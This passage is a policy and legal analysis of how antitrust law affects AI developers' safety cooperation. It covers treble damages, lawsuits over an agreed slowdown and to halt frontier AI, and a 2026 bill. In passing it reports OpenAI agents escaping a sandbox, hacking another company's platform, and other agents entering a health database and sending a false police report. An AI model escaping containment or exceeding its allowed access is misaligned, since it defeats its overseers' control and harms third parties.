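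Antitrust cases are also slow. Older studies that the commission cites found that cartel cases took three to four years or more to reach judgment, and one case in its notes took 14 years. The concrete buyer sued in 1975, and the Supreme Court did not settle the side question of contribution until 1981. Plaintiffs generally have four years to file, so a lawyer who approves a joint project in 2026 may not know before 2030 whether anyone will sue over it.

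Delay has some benefit for defendants, because courts can add interest for the years before judgment only in narrow circumstances. The commission knew of no reported decision that had added it since Congress first allowed it in 1980. Lande argues that treble damages amount to roughly single damages after accounting for the missing interest and other harm that plaintiffs cannot recover.

### What protects defendants

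Judges dismiss many antitrust suits under *Twombly* before discovery. The Supreme Court adopted that standard partly because the cost of discovery can force defendants to settle weak cases. The standard protects developers that slowed down separately more than those that signed a contract or announced a joint plan, because plaintiffs can quote the contract or plan in their complaint. Even then, plaintiffs must describe a plausible harm to competition if the rule of reason applies.

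Plaintiffs must also prove antitrust injury, meaning a loss of the kind that antitrust law exists to prevent. In *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), owners of bowling centers sued a large company that had bought failing centers nearby and kept them open. The Court held that the owners could not recover damages for profits they lost to the added competition. By the same reasoning, a developer could not recover damages for sales it lost because its rivals warned each other about a jailbreak and improved their products. A subscriber who paid for a deliberately delayed model has the right kind of injury, but must prove that the injury occurred.

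A judge must also approve a class action, after finding that the questions the class members share outweigh their individual differences. Developers would argue that a delayed coding feature mattered to a programmer but not to someone who uses the service for recipes, so no single percentage describes every member's loss.

Arbitration clauses can prevent a class action. They require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and companies often combine them with a waiver of the right to join a class. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced such a waiver even though the merchants had shown that proving their antitrust claim would cost each of them far more than they could recover. If each of the 50 million subscribers had to bring a separate claim for $18, most would not bother.

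OpenAI's consumer terms have included an arbitration clause and a class waiver. But because members of a conspiracy are jointly liable, another developer's customers, who have not signed those terms, could also sue OpenAI. State attorneys general have not signed them either. Law firms have also filed thousands of individual arbitration claims at once, which can leave a company with large filing fees.

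Even successful class actions rarely cost defendants three times the loss, because most settle. Leslie's *De Facto Detrebling* explains that judges, who must approve these settlements, have declined since a 1974 appeals court decision to count trebling when they estimate what a class's claims are worth. A settlement can therefore look generous next to the actual loss and still be a small part of the triple damages the law allows. A lawyer who describes the $900 million award as the likely cost of a suit greatly overstates that cost.

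### Whether the threat deters companies

Business groups told the commission that treble damages discourage useful cooperation. The commission accepted that this could happen in theory but received no actual cases or evidence of systematic over-deterrence, and it recommended keeping treble damages. Its finding counts against the strongest claims about a chilling effect but doesn't rule one out, because projects that companies drop early leave little evidence.

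Research on cartels suggests that the penalties are too low. Connor and Lande (2019), in *Does Crime Pay?*, conclude that the great majority of companies in illegal cartels make a profit even after paying every penalty, including private damages. They estimate that American sanctions are 9% to 21% of the level that would best protect victims, and they would raise them about fivefold. Their conclusion depends on how often cartels get caught. The American Antitrust Institute (2014), which favors strong enforcement, cites their earlier review of the research, which put the chance of getting caught at 20% to 24%.

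The same penalty can be too low to deter cartels and high enough to deter lawful cooperation, because cartels are secret and more profitable. A secret cartel that gains $100 million and has a 22% chance of paying $300 million expects to pay $66 million, so it still expects to profit. Suppose instead that developers openly agree to delay their models for a month while software makers fix security flaws. One developer expects to gain $5 million from the better security and sees a 5% chance of having to pay $300 million. It expects to pay $15 million, so it would be sensible to refuse even if the agreement was probably lawful.

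One weakness of the second calculation is that treble damages are a multiple of what customers lost, so a harmless project should produce an award of zero. A company planning such a project still risks legal costs or a mistaken award. But a mistaken award of $300 million is much easier to imagine after a delayed release than after a warning about a jailbreak, because a delay visibly leaves customers without something. Treble damages therefore explain the lack of joint delays better than they explain any lack of warnings.

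The closest evidence on lawful cooperation comes from environmental projects, where companies have complained about competition law for years. The International Chamber of Commerce has published twelve examples of competitors who abandoned joint projects for fear of antitrust sanctions (ICC, 2023). Competition authorities had suspected that the companies wanted an excuse to collude. ICC's *When Chilling Contributes to Warming* reports that some authorities also doubted the pressure on companies because few had asked for guidance. The chamber replies that companies drop projects before approaching an authority. The twelve examples show that the problem exists, but a business lobby selected them, and we can't tell from them how common it is.

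Britain's competition authority asked whether competition law had frustrated environmental projects. The In-house Lawyers Competition Law Association (ICLA UK), which has about 100 members, replied in *Environmental sustainability and the competition and consumer law regimes* that it could not identify "numerous examples". It suggested that managers sometimes rule out a project as too risky before any lawyer sees it. In one of its hypothetical cases, which resembles an AI slowdown, airlines might agree to fly more slowly to reduce emissions, but the law could discourage them from even discussing it.

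Surveys find more fear of competition law than the lawyers could document. The law firm Linklaters commissioned a 2023 poll of 502 sustainability professionals in five countries, including the United States. Linklaters' *Competition Law remains a barrier to sustainability collaborations* reports that 60% said fear of breaking competition rules and the risk of litigation put them off working together. Sustainable Brands reports that the figure was 48% in 2020, and that 56% of respondents gave concrete examples of projects their companies had dropped because of legal risk. Linklaters sells advice on this risk, and people who work on sustainability may prefer to blame the law rather than their own company's budget, but so many concrete examples are hard to dismiss entirely.

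The British lawyers' caution also suggests that treble damages are only part of the explanation. British courts do not treble antitrust damages, and the loser normally pays much of the winner's legal costs, yet the association described many of the same worries. It listed private damages alongside fines, reputational harm and unclear guidance. Even if Congress limited plaintiffs to their actual losses, American companies might stay cautious for these other reasons.

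### Why a company lawyer says no

A lawyer can have personal reasons to advise more caution than the company needs. *Skewing the Results* (Langevoort and Rasmussen, 1997) starts from the fact that clients have trouble judging legal advice. If a court condemns a deal the lawyer approved, everyone can see the apparent mistake, but usually nobody finds out when the lawyer stops a deal that would have been fine.

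In their example, a client is 90% confident that its lawyer gives accurate advice. The lawyer believes a deal has a 30% chance of legal trouble and tells the client so. If trouble comes, the client's confidence falls to 84%. If the lawyer had exaggerated and said 40%, it would have fallen only to 88%. If the deal goes well, exaggerating leaves the client's confidence about one percentage point lower than saying 30% would. The lawyer who exaggerates therefore gives up a little credit if the deal goes well to avoid more blame if it doesn't.

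The imbalance is probably greater for AI safety, because a lawyer gets no credit when an accident doesn't happen, and most of the people it would have hurt have no influence over the lawyer's career.

Langevoort and Rasmussen offer a theory without data, and they wrote mainly about outside law firms, which can earn more by finding risks that need further work. In-house lawyers don't bill by the hour, so they have less of this motive, but they can still be blamed if something goes wrong. Gartner (2019), a consultancy, found some evidence that the problem extends to them. It surveyed more than 200 in-house lawyers and estimated that advice out of line with a company's tolerance for risk cost the company $672,000 per lawyer in lost or reduced opportunities at a median legal department. The survey was not about antitrust, and Gartner sells services to legal departments.

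### Why small exchanges may suffer most

A lawyer will probably block a researcher's phone call more readily than an agreement between chief executives, even though the agreement carries far more legal risk. Suppose the call is worth $10,000 to the company and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a suit that costs $50 million. The expected cost is $50,000, so the lawyer says no. An agreement that the chief executive values at $500 million might have a 10% chance of leading to a $900 million judgment. The expected cost is $90 million, well below the agreement's value, so the company goes ahead.

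The way each request is put to the lawyers widens the gap. They can refuse in a minute when a researcher asks whether a call is allowed, but they spend weeks reducing the risk when a chief executive asks how to make an agreement work. The chief executive also takes responsibility for the decision, so the lawyers have less to fear if it goes badly. Langevoort and Rasmussen expect lawyers to exaggerate risk less when a client makes clear that a matter is important enough to justify some risk. They expect the most exaggeration when the risk is noticeable but not high, and when the law is a broad standard instead of a precise rule. A technical call between competitors, which a court would judge under the rule of reason, fits that description well.

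This could explain why employees of AI developers complain about their lawyers while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked together for weeks in 2026. It also makes executives partly responsible when legal caution discourages small exchanges. Without a waiver from Congress, they could have their lawyers write one set of rules for technical calls, listing which subjects are safe and which, such as prices and release dates, are forbidden. The company would then pay for the legal analysis once instead of for every call, and researchers who followed the rules would not need to ask permission.

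## Buist v. Anthropic, the lawsuit over an AI slowdown

Six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who, like them, pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. Their only claim is under Section 1, and they ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

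Stan points out that the plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. He objects to competitors deciding on safety among themselves. The plaintiffs can therefore win without proving that the companies' concerns are a pretext.

No court had tested any of the allegations by October 3, when Levine (2026) reported on the case in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. The plaintiffs had served all four companies, whose responses were due on October 14 and 15. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins had set the first case conference for December 23. A magistrate judge can decide a civil case only if every party consents, so a district judge could still take over the case.

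### The alleged agreement

Plaintiffs in price-fixing cases usually have to uncover a secret deal, but the Buist plaintiffs allege that this one was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" by the companies. They treat Amodei's essay of September 12 as the offer. According to the complaint, Musk shared it within about an hour with the words "Dario is right". Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the essay the right path forward.

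In July 2026, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives have met privately in a working group since that month. But the plaintiffs have no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses, so they cannot yet show what the group discussed.

Endorsing an essay is different from agreeing to act together. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court required evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Musk's post expresses an opinion and doesn't commit SpaceXAI to anything. Altman promised to give outside evaluators access, but that doesn't hold back any product. Two days later he said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", which is closer to what the plaintiffs need, although he named no date,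 model or amount.

The plaintiffs can reply that competitors rarely write down precise terms, and that courts have inferred conspiracies from a proposal and the conduct that followed it. They may also be able to use the July statement to show that slowing down alone was against each company's interest. But that statement appears to be the one that more than 1,100 people signed, and a petition that widely signed is weak evidence of a pact among four companies.

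The working group is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The federal appeals court for the region held in *In re Musical Instruments* (2015) that attending trade meetings where members exchange information and advocate strategies does not by itself show an illegal agreement. In *Kendall v. Visa* (2008), it required plaintiffs to say who agreed with whom, to do what, and when. The Buist plaintiffs can do this for the public posts, but they have much less detail about the meetings. Their case is weakest against SpaceXAI, which is not among the companies whose executives they link to the July statement or the three that Lehane said were working together.

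A lawsuit over baggage fees shows that a case built on public remarks can last for years. In October 2008, the chief executive of the airline AirTran told analysts that it was ready to charge for a first checked bag but did not want to do so before its main competitor, Delta. Delta announced a fee two weeks later, and AirTran soon followed. Passengers sued in 2009, and a judge in Georgia refused to dismiss the case in 2010. The airlines won in 2017, and an appeals court upheld their victory in 2018. AI developers could likewise win and still spend most of a decade in court. Unlike the Buist plaintiffs, the passengers could also point to action already taken when they sued, since both airlines had introduced the fee.

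### The waiver request as evidence

In the complaint, the plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign of "consciousness of antitrust risk". They argue that the companies asked for permission because they understood that they were coordinating, and that going ahead without it showed intent. The plaintiffs add that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption and no agency ordered the companies to slow down.

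The first half of the argument has some force. A company that plans to slow down by itself has no reason to ask for an antitrust waiver, so the request suggests that Amodei had an agreement in mind. But he was asking about a future step of his plan, which does not show that he had begun to carry it out. A company may also want a waiver for legal certainty.

The second half depends on treating several people as one. Amodei asked for the waiver, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Altman's statement fits a belief that OpenAI's work was lawful at least as well as it fits a decision to break the law. Proof of intent also matters less here than it would in a criminal case.

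The companies cannot be liable merely for asking the government to change the law, and according to Huamani, the plaintiffs do not object to requests for regulation or an exemption. But the Supreme Court noted in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) that a judge may admit evidence of lobbying if it helps to show the purpose of other conduct. An executive who wants a waiver has to describe the proposed cooperation in enough detail to persuade officials, and a plaintiff may later read that description to a jury.

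### Slower progress and measurable loss

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, they have a reasonable argument that Section 1 covers it. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting anything, so the court never ruled on the accusation, but the case shows that enforcers have long objected to agreements that hold back technology. Unlike the carmakers, who allegedly delayed a public benefit, the AI developers want to reduce a public danger, but under the engineers' precedent this better motive may not help them much in court.

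An agreement can violate Section 1 even if nobody carries it out. But to recover damages, the plaintiffs must show that they lost something. They concede that the alleged agreement had not yet affected any product on sale when they sued, but argue that it had already changed each company's incentives to invest and release models.

One defendant, OpenAI, stopped some work after the suit. Fortune reported on September 26 that the company was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. This is poor evidence of a conspiracy, because OpenAI would have had an urgent reason to stop even if Amodei had never written his essay.

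The speed of new releases won't settle the question either. Altman spoke of progress slower than it "otherwise could be", so the comparison is with how fast the companies would have moved without an agreement. If AI is accelerating, a company could release models faster than ever and still be slower than that. The best evidence would be internal, such as a training run that managers postponed after a call with a competitor.

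The plaintiffs call their loss a "quality-adjusted overcharge". A subscriber pays for the current model and for a stream of improvements, so if improvements slow and the price stays the same, the subscriber gets less for the money. The theory makes economic sense, but the amount was tiny when they sued. A subscriber who pays $20 a month paid about $4 between September 12 and 18. Even if the service had immediately become worth 5% less than it should have been, the loss would have been 20 cents.

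ChatGPT subscribers who sued Microsoft in 2025 have a more conventional claim. They allege in *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025) that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI raised their subscription prices. Even so, Microsoft calls their injury indirect and speculative, as Amy Miller (2026) reports in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*. The Buist defendants have a stronger basis for the same objection because their customers' prices did not change.

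The request for an injunction avoids part of this problem, since the Clayton Act lets a plaintiff seek one against a threatened loss. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the threat is real, and therefore that an agreement probably exists. If they win, the court could forbid the companies to coordinate their pace, but each could still slow down on its own.

Arbitration could shrink the case without ending it. OpenAI can invoke the arbitration clause and class waiver in its consumer terms, which may also bind many Claude or Gemini subscribers who once opened a free ChatGPT account. Those terms would not automatically protect the other defendants. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge allowed part of a proposed class action by Claude subscribers to go forward in court, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. That case concerns advertising,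 but it shows that Anthropic's customers can sometimes pursue their claims in court. Microsoft has asked for arbitration in the *Bryant* case although it doesn't sell ChatGPT. If it succeeds by relying on OpenAI's terms, Anthropic and Google may try the same argument against OpenAI's customers.

### Effects on the companies' behavior

The suit confirms that executives who publicly propose a joint slowdown can expect to be sued within days. The plaintiffs relied only on posts and press reports, without a leak or whistleblower, so others could file similar suits cheaply. In terms of the four quantities, L for a public plan to limit the pace of AI includes at least the cost of asking a judge to dismiss a suit, which is small for companies of this size. L is large only if the case survives and the plaintiffs can prove a substantial loss, and both are doubtful.

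The plaintiffs' only claim concerns an agreement to slow improvement, so the suit is not evidence that sharing warnings about jailbreaks or running joint tests is legally risky. The suit also cannot explain why developers were cautious before September 18, although lawyers who predicted such a suit now look more sensible.

The defendants did not immediately answer reporters' questions about the suit. OpenAI's training pause shows that it was still willing to stop work alone and announce it. Amodei kept supporting a slowdown in public, although his turn toward legislation in November may have been partly a response to the suit. It is much harder to tell whether the companies' private talks changed.

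### The suit to halt AI development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued to stop the same companies from developing AI too fast. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. They sued Meta as well as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. As of the next day, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

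Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. The nonprofits allege that hundreds of agents reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. They also describe later incidents in which AI agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

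The plaintiffs want a court order rather than money, but descriptions of its scope differ. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) refers more narrowly to advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

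The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law, so the plaintiffs must identify a law that the companies are breaking. That is easier for hacking than for developing artificial general intelligence or letting AI systems improve themselves, which the plaintiffs also call unlawful. They must also show that they lost money or property. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) may help them, because the state's supreme court let an organization count staff time that it had diverted to deal with a harmful practice. Even so, a judge would probably hesitate to halt a whole industry under a general consumer law.

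### Liability from both sides

Both groups of plaintiffs use executives' statements as evidence. If an executive says that AI is dangerous, the nonprofits can quote the statement to show that the company knows its products are unsafe. If the executive adds that competitors should slow down together, the subscribers can quote that to show a conspiracy. A cautious lawyer would advise the executive to say neither, which would leave the public knowing less about the danger and the companies' plans.

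The suits' demands are compatible, however. A company can satisfy the subscribers by avoiding agreements with competitors, and it can move toward what the nonprofits want by slowing down alone, although that is commercially difficult.

| Choice | Exposure to subscribers | Exposure to the nonprofits | Business lost to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | Low | High | None |
| Slow down alone | Low | Lower | High |
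| Slow down by agreement | High | Lower | Lower, if rivals comply |
| Slow down under a law or court order | Low | Low | Lower, if it binds rivals |

A strong lawsuit against fast development could offset a developer's fear of antitrust law. In the earlier example where antitrust law decided the matter, joining an agreement was worth −1 to the developer, so it stayed out. Suppose the nonprofits' suit now gives it an expected loss of 2 if it continues at full speed. If joining removes that loss, the developer joins, because −1 is better than −2. But if the nonprofits would sue a slower company just as hard, joining is worth −3 and staying out is worth −2, so the developer still stays out. The second scenario may be more realistic, because the nonprofits want development to stop.

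An order against all five companies would also remove the need for an agreement among them, since each would be obeying the court. If the companies instead worked out a pause together and settled with the nonprofits on those terms, they would risk violating antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that a settlement can violate antitrust law. In that case, a drug company had allegedly paid potential competitors to delay their cheaper versions of its product.

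## What enforcers have signalled and whether developers asked for protection

Company lawyers watch federal officials as well as private plaintiffs, because only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act and a federal investigation often sets off private suits. Developers would have a good reason to hold back if the agencies were plainly hostile to safety cooperation. But their complaint that antitrust law stops them from cooperating would be harder to believe if the agencies offered ways to clear a plan and developers never tried them.

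### The withdrawn guidelines

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which companies could consult for more than 24 years. The guidelines described two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally sue. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The other covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se.

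The FTC voted three to two to withdraw the guidelines in December 2024, and the Justice Department joined it. The majority said the guidelines were no longer reliable and referred companies to the statutes and court decisions. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against withdrawal.

The loss matters more for joint research than for a pause. Two developers that designed safety tests together might have qualified for the research zone, since several other companies could do the same work. An agreement among all the leading developers to slow down would have qualified for neither zone, because those developers hold most of the market and a court might condemn the agreement per se.

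In 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. Just Security names six respondents who asked for guidance on AI, all of them researchers or policy groups, including RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks. The list is not complete, and developers may have commented too. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security wrote about the July bill. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking its experts whether the agencies should issue any.

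In April 2026, Assefi warned developers about unlawful collaboration, while the administration promised in a policy document to help companies "better coordinate" against distillation. A lawyer could reconcile the two statements by treating distillation as a special case, but companies cannot tell from that promise which conversations are legally safe.

### What officials said about an exemption

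In August 2026, Ferguson said that competition among developers of language models looked healthy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. His comments should reassure developers who want to run joint tests. But he would probably see an agreement to release fewer models as harmful, because his evidence of healthy competition was that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were releasing models almost every week.

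Ferguson was harsher on September 15, three days after Amodei's essay. At an event at Georgetown University, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He thought they wanted barriers to entry to protect them from challengers. Godoy reports that Ferguson did not name Anthropic and noted that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

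Ferguson attacked the request for special protection. In the remarks Godoy reports, he did not call the companies' existing cooperation illegal, although Lehane disclosed on the same day that they had been cooperating for several weeks. A developer could reasonably conclude that the FTC would oppose a waiver, but not that it was about to sue over joint safety work.

Attorney General Todd Blanche was more neutral. Yildirim reports that he told Bloomberg he did not want to prejudge an exemption before consulting the rest of the administration. He added that his department was there to support the president's policies. The administration's "moat-digging" remark, reported by Law360, suggests that it rejected a broad exemption.

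Congress would have to pass any exemption, and two Republican senators rejected the idea at a hearing on September 15. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reposts a Politico report in which Josh Hawley says "absolutely not" to letting three or four of the world's most powerful companies "collude together". Ted Cruz suggested that companies about to destroy the world should stop. His advice assumes that stopping alone is viable for each company, which the developers deny.

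### Cases against agreements with a public purpose

The cases enforcers support are a better guide to the risk than what enforcers say. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard. The states alleged that the three firms had used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production, and cited the firms' public membership in climate groups. The FTC and the Justice Department filed a joint statement supporting the states' legal arguments in May 2025, and a federal judge let most of the case proceed that August.

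Also in August 2025, the FTC closed an investigation of truck makers after four of them disowned an agreement with California. They had promised to follow the state's emissions rules even if the rules failed in court.

These cases are fairly similar to an agreed slowdown in AI. In each, enforcers objected to large companies agreeing to limit a product, even though the limits were meant to benefit the public. A state regulator's involvement did not protect the truck makers either. However, both cases concerned climate policies that the administration opposes. It might be more lenient toward an agreement it likes, such as one to keep new models away from Chinese companies.

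Warnings and joint tests don't limit a product, so these cases have little bearing on them. A government case against such work would have strongly supported the July bill, but neither Just Security nor the sponsors' announcement mentions one. The omission is weak evidence that no such case existed, because agencies often close investigations without announcing them.

The government therefore adds little to L for technical exchanges and a good deal for an agreed slowdown.

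### Three ways to ask for protection

A company worried about antitrust liability can ask the Justice Department for a **business review letter**. The company must describe conduct it has not yet begun and disclose all the relevant facts and documents. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it might sue, or that it declines to take a position. It can change its mind later, but according to its regulations, it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure.

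An **FTC advisory opinion** works in a similar way. The commission can answer novel or important questions itself, and its staff can answer others, though a staff opinion does not bind the commission. If the commission withdraws its own opinion, it will not act against a company that relied on it in good faith and promptly stops the conduct.

A **notification** under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires no approval. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, members of a joint venture tell both agencies who they are and what they plan to do. The government then publishes a notice, usually within 30 days. Anyone who later sues over the disclosed conduct can recover only their actual losses.

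| Route | Usual time | What the company gains | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Often months | A statement of whether the Justice Department intends to sue | The FTC, states and private plaintiffs |
| FTC advisory opinion | Often months | The view of the commission or its staff | The Justice Department, states and private plaintiffs |
| Notification | No wait for approval | Single instead of treble damages | All plaintiffs, but for smaller damages |

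The COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly the agencies can work. In March 2020 they promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In early April the Justice Department cleared five medical supply distributors to work with the government to get masks and other equipment to hospitals. In July it allowed six drug companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments, as long as they did not exchange prices.

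The usual delay therefore depends partly on the agencies' priorities, and they could make a similar promise about urgent AI dangers. But the pandemic projects were meant to increase the supply of products for patients. Officials would need much longer to decide whether competitors may agree to give customers less, and they might well refuse.

### Whether developers have used these routes

MLCommons, an AI benchmarking association whose founding members include Google and Meta, first filed a notification under the act in 2020. It has since published a safety test for chatbots. Its filing covers a standing organization rather than a particular safety agreement between rivals, but it shows that AI companies can use the act when they work through a formal body.

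It is less clear whether Anthropic, OpenAI or the Frontier Model Forum has asked for a letter or an opinion. The Justice Department publishes a business review request when it answers it, so a withdrawn or pending request could remain secret. Just Security gives no example of a developer that asked and waited for months, though such a case would have supported its argument. Singh, who recommended a letter for Project Glasswing, evidently did not know of one. Both suggest, but do not prove, that the leading developers had not asked.

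If developers had not asked for protection, they could partly defend themselves with Just Security's points about slow replies and unsuitable contracts. But a company can ask the Justice Department to approve a standing procedure instead of requesting a new letter for every warning. In 2000 the department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for power companies, to exchange information about cyber threats. In October 2014 it cleared a platform on which companies could share data about attacks anonymously. The Frontier Model Forum could describe a similar system in advance, including which subjects its members may discuss and who may attend.

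The objection about contracts is also weaker for the Forum than for two researchers who want to talk, because the Forum's members signed a written agreement on sharing information in 2025. The 1993 act covers some joint exchanges of research information, so a notification might have given that agreement some protection for little effort.

The need for a fixed plan is a better excuse when developers do not yet know what they want to do, because a joint response to a danger nobody has seen is hard to describe in a letter. That excuse is weak for the pause that Alaga and Schuett designed, which has defined tests, triggers and conditions for resuming. Developers could have submitted that plan at any time since 2023. Even a refusal would have helped them by showing Congress that the law prevents such cooperation.

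A refusal would also have been public, and a customer who later sued could have quoted it, so a developer might prefer uncertainty to a clear no. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were probably also too late to ask about work that had been going on for weeks, because the department reviews only future conduct.

The routes also leave much of the risk in place. In the earlier example where antitrust law decided the matter, a developer stayed out because L was 2 and the sum was −1. If nine-tenths of L came from private suits and the states, a letter that removed all the risk from federal enforcers would cut L only to 1.8, and the developer would still stay out. A notification could do more. If L consisted entirely of expected treble damages, replacing them with single damages would cut L to about 0.7. The sum would then be slightly positive, and the developer would join.

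The act excludes most agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture. Developers could easily get protection for building safety tests together by notifying the government, but that kind of cooperation already carried fairly little antitrust risk. A promise to stop training their own models would probably not qualify.

A developer's failure to seek a letter is therefore some evidence against its claim that antitrust law prevents routine information-sharing, but only slight evidence against a claim that the law prevents a pause.

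### The July 2026 bill

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would go much further than a letter. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, along with a bipartisan pair of House members. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of danger:

- theft, distillation or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
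- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of the dangers above
- weak security that exposes a model to unauthorized access and creates one of these dangers, or that lets one of the four countries in.

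Companies could exchange information about these dangers and lend one another staff, software or data. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI, provided they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the danger and the proposed restriction.

This is broader than the bill's emphasis on foreign attackers suggests. Amodei's proposed limits on the pace of AI could qualify if they were aimed at dangerous self-improvement. The bill requires notice but sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay. Its definition of antitrust law, borrowed from the 2015 cybersecurity statute, includes state law, so the bill would reduce the risk of state suits, which a letter cannot do.

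Despite this protection, customers could sue a company and force it to defend itself, because the company has to prove its good faith. It must also show that dealing with a listed danger was its "exclusive purpose", with other purposes making up only an "insubstantial part" of the action. A judge may be unable to decide this until after discovery, so the case could last for years.

This test could be awkward to apply to distillation. A developer that stops a Chinese company from copying its model protects both national security and its own revenue. A plaintiff could argue that protecting revenue was more than an insubstantial part of the purpose. A plaintiff could make the same argument against a slowdown by citing Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". The information-sharing protection also excludes boycotts, so developers would still be wise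 to decide separately whose accounts to close.

The bill's safeguards against abuse are less complete for joint delays than for information-sharing. The bill states that its protection for information-sharing does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but it does not say the same for delays. The main safeguards for delays are the purpose test and the Justice Department's power to seek an injunction. The department could not use that power against an otherwise protected delay merely because customers were losing too much.

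The companies' notices would be confidential. Developers could describe a dangerous ability candidly without alerting criminals, but customers and smaller competitors could not use the notices to check whether a delay was justified.

### Who has backed the bill

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) listed 14 endorsers at the bill's introduction, and Google was the only AI developer among them. Google's spokesman praised clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on "much-needed standards and benchmarks", but he did not mention joint delays. The endorsement is therefore better evidence that Google wants to exchange information than that it wants to slow down.

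The other endorsers include safety groups that do not usually speak for the industry. One of them, the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Google and four other companies less than four months later in the case that seeks to halt advanced AI development. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that if companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". His group evidently supports the bill partly to test whether the companies are sincere.

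Anthropic and OpenAI were not on the list. OpenAI's absence is consistent with Lehane's later view that the company did not expect to need a waiver. Anthropic's absence is more surprising, because its chief executive asked for government help seven weeks after the sponsors had introduced a bill that might provide it. But the list shows only who was ready to be named on the first day, and a company can support a bill later or lobby for it privately. Its public lobbying reports would name the bill but not the company's position on it. Open support from Anthropic for the bill's conditions would be stronger evidence of good faith than its general request for a waiver.

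The bill's prospects are uncertain. In July the Senate sent its version to its Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105*, 2026), and the House did the same with its own version (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914*, 2026). Hawley, Cruz and Schiff all sit on the Senate committee. Some senators had tried a faster route, securing a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill at one stage of the 2026 negotiations (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). The idea therefore had support in the Senate before Amodei's essay made it controversial. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

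## Whether past legal protections led rivals to cooperate more

Supporters of the July 2026 bill expect AI developers to cooperate more once Congress lowers the antitrust risk. Congress has done this for other industries, with a 1984 law that protected joint research and a 2015 law that protected the exchange of data about cyberattacks. If antitrust law had been the main obstacle to cooperation in those fields, cooperation should have risen soon after each law passed. The available counts of cooperation rose, but they later fell steeply while the protection was still in force. Both laws also came at the same time as other changes that could explain the rise.

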